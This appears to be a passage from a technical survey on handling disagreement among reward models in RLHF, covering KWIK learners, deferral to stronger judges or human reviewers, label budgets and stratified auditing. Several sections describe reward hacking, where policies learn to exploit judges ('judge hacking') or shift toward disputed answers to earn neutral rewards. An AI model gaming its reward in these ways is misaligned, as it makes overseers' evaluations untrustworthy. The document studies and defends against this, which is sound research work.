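The assumption that the true rule is among the hypotheses is also doubtful for reward models. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) dropped this assumption and proved the weaker result that a system can decline to judge some items and match the best available hypothesis on the rest. Under certain conditions, the share it declines shrinks as it gets more labels. But the best hypothesis will still overrate confident answers if all the available ones do. They also had to approximate their method because computing it exactly is too slow.

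### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Selective classification assumes that new items resemble the training items, but a policy in training keeps changing what it writes. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposes a framework, KWIK, that allows for such changes. An adversary may choose every input, even in response to what the learner does. The learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or output "I don't know" and receive a label. The probability of even one inaccurate answer must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed limit.

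The simplest KWIK algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses. It answers when they agree and asks for a label when they don't, then deletes every hypothesis that the label contradicts. Each request removes at least one hypothesis, so a list of H hypotheses leads to at most H − 1 requests. In one of the paper's examples, a bar has one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them. With ten customers there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 89 observations to predict whether there will be a fight on any evening, although there are 1,024 possible groups of customers.

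Applied to five reward models, the same algorithm would request at most four judgements. If a person preferred A, it would delete the fifth model and then follow the other four wherever they agreed, even if they all rewarded a confident tone. Its accuracy is guaranteed only if one of the five models is correct, though the limit on requests holds either way.

A learner needs many more requests when the answers are noisy. To learn the probability that a coin lands heads to within ε, a KWIK learner needs ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) tosses, which is about 185 for an accuracy of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. Preferences that vary from person to person are noisy in the same way. For some simple families of rules, the number of requests grows exponentially.

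### Inductive ambiguity identification

Alignment researchers took up this idea to keep people involved in the decisions of advanced AI systems. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls it inductive ambiguity identification, a name from a 2014 research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The goal is for a system to recognize when its training data don't settle the right answer, and to ask a person only then.

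In an old parable, a neural network seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All its photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so it had learned to measure brightness. A KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner with one hypothesis for tank type and another for brightness would ask about the first bright picture of an American tank. The *inductive ambiguity* entry on LessWrong suggests asking a broader question, which is what category the user had in mind. For reward models, a developer could similarly ask whether a confident tone should count in an answer's favour, which might resolve many disputes at once.

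Taylor and colleagues noted that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple hypotheses, and that a version that still works when the true hypothesis isn't among those the learner considers can need exponentially many labels. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from MIRI, where Taylor worked, suggests that the true hypothesis will be missing because the real world is too big to fit inside the learner.

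Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a version closer to an ensemble, in which the learner consults 100 experts and asks a person only when the experts with good records disagree. In the five-model example, the fifth model's disagreement would trigger a review only if that model had done well in earlier disputes. This reduces the number of reviews but ignores a model that is usually wrong and occasionally the only one to detect a problem.

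Taylor and colleagues also wanted learners to detect patterns that none of their hypotheses can explain. Measuring how unfamiliar an item is might flag these patterns when disagreement can't.

### Sending unfamiliar comparisons to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use unfamiliarity as the signal for deferral. They have one reward model and no ensemble. It reads both answers together and predicts the difference in their scores, so there is no arbitrary offset to remove. An added layer measures how far the pair is from the training data:

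u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ).

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the pair, λ is a scaling constant, and Σ is a matrix calculated from the training pairs. The product φᵀΣφ is small for pairs like those in training and large for unfamiliar ones. The researchers chose this signal because it reflects model uncertainty, which a better judge may resolve, and leaves out label noise. When u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

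The reward model had 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,766 comparisons. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench when the researchers sent either the most uncertain pairs or the same number of random pairs to the judge.

| Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
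| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending the judge the most uncertain quarter of the pairs achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from sending all of them. The gains were bigger on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark where the judge had a much larger advantage. Sending 26.7% of the pairs there raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.6%, compared with 73.5% when the pairs were chosen at random.

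The chat questions in RewardBench show why the judge's advantage on each item matters more than its overall accuracy. The reward model was right on 95.8% of them and the judge on 95.5%, so replacing the reward model with the judge would not have improved accuracy. Using both, with uncertainty routing at the 42.5% setting, raised accuracy to 98.3%.

On RewardBench's safety questions, random routing reached 91.6% at the same setting, while uncertainty routing reached 90.0%, barely above the 89.4% without a judge. This suggests that the reward model made many of its safety mistakes on familiar pairs, where it was confident. The evidence is thin, though: random routing also beat the 91.1% from sending every pair to the judge, so luck probably played a part, and uncertainty routing did better on RM-Bench's safety questions, by 92.7% to 91.6%. If confident safety errors are common, finding them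 requires checking pairs on which the reward model is confident.

The researchers then trained policies using about 20,000 prompts with four answers each. They used two benchmarks, both scored by AI judges, to measure how often each policy's answers beat a reference model's.

| Reward used in training | Share of pairs sent | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 24.5% | 22.31% |
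| Reward model alone | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% |
| Judge for uncertain pairs | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% |
| Judge for random pairs | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% |
| Judge for uncertain pairs | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% |
| Judge for random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% |

Uncertainty routing was better in each comparison, but by at most 2.4 points. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the policy trained with 6.4% random routing tied for the best score. The results support deferring unfamiliar pairs, but they provide little evidence about human oversight, because no person judged anything during training. Xu, Lu and colleagues mention sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators only as a possible extension.

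### Setting a threshold that people would accept

A developer who lets an AI judge handle some of the deferred cases also has to know when to trust that judge. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use a small set of human labels to choose how confident the judge must be to decide a case. They start with the strictest threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they count how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on the cases it would decide, and calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They stop before this limit exceeds the target.

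Suppose we want to be 90% certain that the judge disagrees with people on at most 10% of items. If it disagrees on 12 of 200 items, the upper limit on its disagreement rate is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. If it disagrees on 16, the threshold fails because the upper limit is about 11%, even though the observed rate is only 8%.

The judge's stated confidence was a poor basis for deciding when to defer, because even GPT-4-turbo overestimated how often people would agree with it. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaged the results. On one dataset this reduced the calibration error from 0.215 to 0.095. Examples with random labels reduced the error to 0.113, so most of the improvement didn't depend on imitating real people.

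They then arranged three judges from cheapest to most expensive and passed each comparison to the next judge until one was confident enough to decide. On Reddit summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the judges met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. They decided 55.7% of the comparisons, leaving 44.3% for people, and more than half of those decisions didn't need GPT-4-turbo. The guarantee assumes that new comparisons come from the same source as the human labels, which is no longer true once a policy is trained against the verdicts.

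The judges mostly abstained on comparisons that people also found subjective. Under the cost rule, these are often the cases where another opinion helps least, so a developer might do better to write a guideline for them or accept either answer than to send each one to a reviewer.

For factual questions, an uncertain judge can search for more information before deferring to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web, evaluates the answer again, and flags it for human review only if it is still uncertain. This helps because the search gives the judge information it lacked, which rereading the same text can't do.

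### Dividing labels between people and AI

The same choice arises before training, when a developer has to decide which comparisons people should label and which can go to an AI annotator. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, begin by having a language model label every pair. They train a reward model on those labels and calculate how far it puts the labelled winner ahead of the loser. Then they treat the pairs in three ways:

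- If the labelled winner is far ahead, they keep the label.
- If it is far behind, they reverse the label without asking anyone, because it contradicts a strong pattern in the rest of the data.
- Between these extremes, they ask people about the pairs most likely to be wrong.

The reward model is retrained on the corrected labels, and the process is repeated. On two datasets, the final labels were about as accurate as those from full human annotation but took only 6 to 7% of the human effort.

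The method relies on the AI annotator's mistakes being exceptions. If the annotator prefers longer answers throughout the dataset, the reward model learns that preference, and the wrong labels are among those it predicts most confidently. As a safeguard, people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, chosen from those where the reward model is most confident. This check should reveal a serious mismatch but could easily miss a bias that affects one pair in 20.

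Under the cost rule, people should label the comparisons where they most outperform the AI annotator. These aren't necessarily the hardest ones, since people may struggle with those too.

COACT, by Xu, Parmar and colleagues, proves that if AI labels are wrong at random with probability ε, each is worth roughly (1 − 2ε)² of a correct label, so four labels that are wrong 25% of the time are worth about one that is always right. The formula doesn't hold when the errors all lean in the same direction.

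### Reviewers' time and mistakes

Human reviewers could not easily replace the judge in the policy training experiment. At the highest setting, Xu, Lu and colleagues sent the judge 21,363 pairs in one pass through the prompts. One person would need about 1,780 hours, most of a working year, to compare that many pairs at the five minutes each that Gleave and Irving assumed. Even the lowest setting would take about 640 hours.

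Pairs deferred for uncertainty also take longer to judge than average. When the researchers sent 24.1% of RewardBench to the judge, the run took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 seconds with random ones. Sending uncertain pairs was still a better use of time, since a 245-second run with fewer of them was more accurate than the 361-second random run. But a time budget based on the average comparison would be too low, and reviewers who see only hard cases may need even longer.

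A developer can control the workload by choosing the number of deferrals and setting the threshold to match. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) do this in *ReDAct* for AI agents that carry out household tasks in text-based simulations. They set the threshold so that a small model calls a larger one a chosen number of times per task, on average. Deferring about 15% of decisions matched the success rate of using the larger model throughout. The actual number of calls differed slightly from the target because the larger model's actions led to situations that the small model wouldn't have reached. This problem is worse in policy training, so the developer would need to reset the threshold as the policy changes.

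Reviewers' errors reduce the benefit of deferring, through h in the cost rule. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and AI labelling on a large scale, tested labelling methods against its own human-verified data. On two groups of comparisons, people without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% and 76% of the time. People guiding language models, with similar verified examples to draw on, reached 93% and 84%. The gap was widest on objective tasks, where tools can check facts. The verified labels may favour the project's own procedure, but the result is a reason not to assume that a person's unaided opinion is correct.

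Annotators also differ in how carefully they work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) questions the usual assumption that each label faithfully samples the population's preferences, and studies how to test annotators and reward careful work. A careless label does more harm when it settles a deferred judgement than it would in a large training set, where other labels can outweigh it.

A reviewer can also make the same mistake as the reward models. If A's made-up fact is plausible enough to earn high scores from four models, it may convince a hurried reader too. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a plagiarized novel, which is easier to produce than to detect, even for a reader more intelligent than the system that wrote it. Review is therefore more reliable if the person has time to check claims and can see what the models disagree about. However, telling the reviewer which answer most models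 scored higher could sway the verdict.

### What the policy receives in the meantime

An AI judge can answer during a training step, but a person may take hours or days, and training can't wait for each verdict. The temporary reward used in the meantime can change the direction of training. Suppose the policy has written only A and B, and training encourages each answer according to its lead over the other. A leads by 0.5 on the mean score, so training would encourage it, but with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5, A trails by 0.7 and training would discourage it. Leaving the pair out of training keeps it from affecting the policy until the person has decided.

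Leaving a disputed pair out of training until it is judged is the most cautious choice for a single pair, but it has side effects if many pairs are waiting. The policy then learns only from pairs the reward models agree on, so nothing counteracts their shared errors. Because a neutral reward is better than a negative one, the policy could also learn to write disputed answers on prompts where it would otherwise write bad ones, which would lengthen the queue. A rising share of deferred pairs would be a sign of this and a reason to pause training.

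The judge used by Xu, Lu and colleagues can only name a winner or declare a tie. They treat a win as a probability close to 100% and convert that probability into a difference in scores, and they count a tie as a difference of zero. If "close to 100%" means 99%, a win counts as a lead of 4.6 points, almost four times the 1.2-point lead that a typical model in the example gives A. Deferred pairs can then dominate training, which is reasonable only if the judge is very reliable. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the same conversion gives a lead of 1.4 points.

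If a verdict arrives late, the policy may no longer produce the answers that were judged. The verdict can still be used to correct the reward models, or to train the policy with a method such as DPO that learns from stored pairs of answers.

When the system is answering a real user, the developer can have it return an answer that none of the models rates badly. In the example, every model scores B between 0.5 and 0.9, so the user gets B immediately, and a reviewer can decide later whether A would have been better. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the system can wait for the reviewer's reply before acting.

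## Dividing a fixed budget of human labels

Querying and deferral draw on the same limited pool of reviewers, and both usually use them for comparisons where the candidate reward models disagree. To find out how common shared errors are, a developer also has to use some labels on comparisons where the models agree.

### An illustrative calculation

In an invented example, five reward models compare 10,000 pairs of answers, agreeing on 9,000 and disagreeing on 1,000. The majority picks the worse answer in 40% of the disputed pairs (400 errors) and 5% of the agreed pairs (450 errors). So more than half of the errors are in pairs that disagreement doesn't flag.

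The developer has a budget of 500 labels. We assume every label is correct and replaces the majority's choice for that pair. The last column of the table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the resulting estimate of the majority's overall error rate.

| Plan | Disputed pairs labelled | Agreed pairs labelled | Errors corrected | Errors left | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
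| Disputed pairs only | 500 | 0 | 200 | 650 | No estimate |
| Random pairs | About 50 | About 450 | 43 | 807 | 1.2 |
| Mostly disputed | 400 | 100 | 165 | 685 | 2.0 |
| Mostly agreed | 100 | 400 | 60 | 790 | 1.1 |

Labelling only disputed pairs corrects almost five times as many errors as labelling random ones. But it leaves all 450 errors the models share uncorrected, and the developer can't use the 500 labels to estimate how many errors the agreed pairs contain.

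Moving 100 labels to a random sample of agreed pairs lowers the number of corrections from 200 to 165. The developer can expect to find about five errors in the sample, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11% for the shared error rate, or about 200 to 1,000 errors among all the agreed pairs. This range is wide, but it rules out both a negligible and a disastrous error rate.

If the errors the audit finds have a common cause, such as a reward for invented citations, a fix that removes 8% of the remaining shared errors makes up for the 35 lost corrections. But the audit can easily miss rare faults. A sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 2% of agreed pairs, but only a 39% chance if the fault affects 0.5%.

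### When each plan wins

The calculation counts only direct corrections, not any benefit from retraining. By that measure, a label helps most where the majority is wrong most often. The next table varies the assumed rates, again with 10,000 pairs and 500 labels. "Mostly disputed" means labeling 400 disputed and 100 agreed pairs.

| Pairs disputed | Wrong when disputed | Wrong when agreed | Corrected, disputed only | Corrected, random | Corrected, mostly disputed | Shared errors |
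|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 1% | 200 | 25 | 161 | 90 |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 200 | 43 | 165 | 450 |
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 100 | 78 | 95 | 1,350 |
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 100 | 123 | 105 | 2,250 |
| 50% | 38% | 8% | 190 | 115 | 160 | 400 |
| 50% | 46% | 23% | 230 | 173 | 207 | 1,150 |

Random labelling corrects more errors only in the fourth row, where the majority is wrong more often when the models agree than when they disagree. In the third row, an audit would result in only five fewer corrections and would uncover a much larger problem than the disputes.

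The last two rows use error rates from real panels. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) reports that the majority vote of 17 language-model judges was wrong on 23% of items from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on 34% of items from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two answers. In the half of each set with the lowest uncertainty, by a standard entropy measure, the majority was still wrong on 8% of MMLU items and 23% of Chatbot Arena items. The error rates in the other half must then have been about 38% and 46%. Agreement among the judges was clearly a poor guarantee of correctness on Chatbot Arena, though some of the errors there probably reflect differences in users' tastes.

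Ba and colleagues reduced the error rates in the safest half to 6% and 20% with a score that rises with the panel's uncertainty. The score also rises when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the pattern of the other judges' verdicts, or when swapping the order of the answers or rewording the instructions changes the verdicts. A developer could run similar checks on agreed pairs to find some suspicious ones, but a fifth of the apparently safe Chatbot Arena verdicts were still wrong.

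The choice of which pairs to label also depends on how much harm each error does, as in the rule for deferral. If the error rate is 40% on disputed pairs and 5% on agreed pairs, it is better to check an agreed pair when an error there does more than eight times as much harm as an error on a disputed pair.

### Measuring accuracy from an uneven sample

Labels from disputed pairs alone make the majority look much less accurate than it is. In the main example, the majority is right on 60% of the disputed pairs but on 91.5% of all pairs. Assuming the models are right whenever they agree gives 96% for all pairs, which is too high. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) call this problem verification bias in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. It also arises in medicine when only patients with a positive screening result get a second, more reliable test, because nobody learns how many cases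 the screening missed.

A developer can conclude very little from the labels without assumptions about the unlabelled pairs. If the developer labels 500 disputed pairs and finds the majority of reward models right on 300, the majority's accuracy over all 10,000 pairs could be anywhere from 3% to 98%. Labelling another 100 pairs on which the models agree hardly narrows this range. The audit is informative because the developer picks the pairs at random, which makes them likely to resemble the unlabelled ones.

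In stratified sampling, the developer divides the pairs into groups, called strata, and labels a random sample from each. The overall error rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. Pooling the 500 labels from the "mostly disputed" plan without weighting would give 165/500, or 33%.

The variance of the stratified estimate is the sum over the groups of

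w² · (1 − n/N) · s²/n,

where w is the group's share of all pairs, N is its size, n is the number of labels and s² is the variance of the outcomes within the group. With 400 disputed and 100 agreed pairs, about 99% of this variance comes from the agreed group, because it is large and has few labels. The most precise plan, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to N × s. In the example that means about 100 disputed and 400 agreed pairs, the reverse of the plan that corrects more errors. A developer therefore has to decide how much precision is worth buying with corrections.

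Choi and colleagues tested stratified sampling on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, grouping GPT-5.5's responses by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimate of its accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more. Neyman allocation, which requires knowing each group's variance in advance, reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.41. The models' stated confidence was often far from their actual accuracy, but this didn't bias the estimates because confidence was used only to form the groups. Disagreement between reward models can also be used to form groups, even if it is a poor measure of risk.

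If the chance of selection varies from pair to pair, the developer can weight each label by one divided by that chance. In the "mostly disputed" plan, a disputed pair has a 40% chance of selection, so its label counts 2.5 times, while an agreed pair has a one-in-90 chance, so its label counts 90 times. The 160 errors in disputed pairs and five in agreed pairs then represent 160 × 2.5 + 5 × 90 = 850 errors, the correct total. Weighting cannot correct for pairs that had no chance of selection, and very small chances make the estimate unstable because a single error can stand for hundreds.

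*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this instability by starting from a prediction for every item. If m is the predicted label, y is the human label and π is the chance of an audit, an audited item contributes m + (y − m)/π and an unaudited item contributes m. For example, suppose the prediction is 0.8, the human label would be 1, and the chance of an audit is 10%. The item contributes 2.8 if audited and 0.8 if not, which averages to exactly 1. The average equals the human label however bad the prediction is, but a good prediction makes the estimate more precise.

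Gao, Hu and colleagues' method gives every item a minimum chance of a human audit and raises that chance where human labels are hardest to predict. Unlike ordinary 95% intervals, its confidence intervals remain valid if the developer checks the result after every label and stops once it is precise enough. The method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average human preference on Chatbot Arena with an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method.

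*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), which checked the tasks in a software-security benchmark, includes a small audit of agreed cases. Two rounds of labelling by language models agreed on 1,400 tasks and disagreed on 107, which went to experts. Reviewers examined 90 of the agreed tasks without seeing the models' labels and found two errors, a raw rate of 2.2%. Both were in a group of 149 tasks that the researchers had sampled more heavily, so the weighted rate was 0.85%, or about 12 of the 1,400 tasks. The sample was too small to rule out a higher rate in at least one group, where the upper limit was 7.5%.

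An AI judge could audit many more pairs, but people would have to measure its errors first. Let s be the share of correct answers the judge accepts, a the share of wrong answers it accepts, and q its overall acceptance rate. The true accuracy is then (q − a)/(s − a). If s and a are close, small errors in measuring them cause large errors in the result. Choi and colleagues calculated that using a judge would save human labels in only six of 56 judge-model pairings on their text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

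### Why the split needs revisiting

An audit measures errors on the answers the policy was writing when the developer drew the sample. Further training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that all the candidate models overrate. In the example, suppose that after more training the number of disputed pairs has halved to 500 of 10,000, but the error rate among agreed pairs has doubled to 10%. The majority now makes 200 + 950 = 1,150 errors, up from 850. With 500 labels, the developer could check every disputed pair and still miss more than four-fifths of the errors.

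Disagreement doesn't always fall during training. It rose in Coste and colleagues' simulation when the policy trained on the mean score.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how quickly a judge can become unreliable by training small policies on school mathematics problems, with a single fixed language model's verdicts as the reward. With a 500-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate on test problems rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. The judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers written during training rose from 27% to 86%, and its rejection rate for them had halved after about 26 training steps. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance of wrong answers rose less, from 16% to 47%. The runs had no KL penalty and no ensemble, so judges may not become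 unreliable as quickly in other setups, but an error rate measured before training can go out of date within a single run.

At least part of each audit should sample records uniformly at random, because errors can move away from the places where earlier audits found them. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated this with 4,000 records and about 100 labels, in a case built so that the errors had moved without changing anything visible in the records. Sampling guided by past errors gave a typical estimation error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform random sampling. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time, compared with 93.9% for uniform sampling.

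Small audits are also slow to detect change. If the shared error rate rises from 5% to 10%, two audits of 100 labels each have only about a one-in-four chance of showing a statistically significant increase. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 430 labels in each audit. A developer with 100 labels per round can detect a large, sudden increase in errors, but has to combine several rounds to detect a gradual one.

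### A full cycle

These methods can be combined in a repeating cycle:

1. **Score.** Sample answers from the current policy, put the candidates' scores on a common scale, and store every candidate's score.
2. **Penalize.** Train the policy for a limited number of steps on the mean score, or on a mildly pessimistic one if optimization is strong. Then sample new answers and score them.
3. **Query.** Send a random sample of the disputed pairs to reviewers and record each pair's chance of selection.
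4. **Audit.** Add a random sample of agreed pairs, mixed in so that reviewers can't tell which are which. Agreed answers with very high scores can form a separate group, since training favours them.
5. **Retrain.** Estimate the error rates, look for patterns in the errors, and retrain the candidates on all the labels collected so far. Then choose a new split and begin again.

The developer has to estimate the error rates before retraining. Once audit labels are added to the training data, they are no longer a fair test of the retrained models, so each round needs new audit labels.

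In a simulation of repeated RLHF, Wolf and colleagues found it most reliable to restart from the original policy each time the reward model was retrained. Policies that continued from the previous round started with its overoptimized behavior and often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting gives up some possible progress, but it prevents a mistake in one round from carrying over into the next.

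*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that repeatedly optimizing against the same panel can expose its shared blind spots, and recommends testing whether an answer that exploits one judge also fools the others. In the cycle, errors from the audit would provide ready-made test cases for any new candidate.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Researchers have tested parts of this cycle with equal labeling budgets, mostly using AI labels. The simulation by Wolf and colleagues is the closest to a comparison between combining reward models and retraining them, because every method received the same number of new labels per round. Pooling the labels from every round was clearly better with reward models of 70 million parameters. With 160 million, taking the mean or minimum score of the models from all rounds worked nearly as well by the fourth round. The advantage of pooling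 may shrink as reward models grow, though both sizes are tiny.

In routing experiments by Xu, Lu and colleagues, deferring uncertain pairs to the judge worked better than deferring the same number of random pairs. The evidence for selective querying is less consistent. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports higher reward-model accuracy with a simulated annotator and tight label budgets, but Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage over random choice in online DPO.

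In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab tested whether prompts that judges disagree on are more useful for training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with three rounds of DPO, choosing prompts either by high disagreement between judges or at random, with the same number of pairs. A separate judge scored the policies trained on disputed prompts 0.023 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The labels came from the average score of the same judges, so the pilot did not test whether human labels on disputed prompts would help.

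None of these experiments gives choosing, combining, querying and deferral the same number of human labels and then compares the resulting policies. Afrin and Shihab describe controls that such an experiment would need. For example, disputed prompts may be longer or harder than others, so the random group should include one version matched for length and another matched for initial score. They also treat each complete training run as one observation, because the same chance variation in training affects all of a policy's answers. Their pilot had three runs per method. Labelling disputed prompts did better in all three pairs of runs, but the exact test they used gave a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three pairs. Reaching the usual 0.05 threshold would take at least six pairs, all with the same method ahead.
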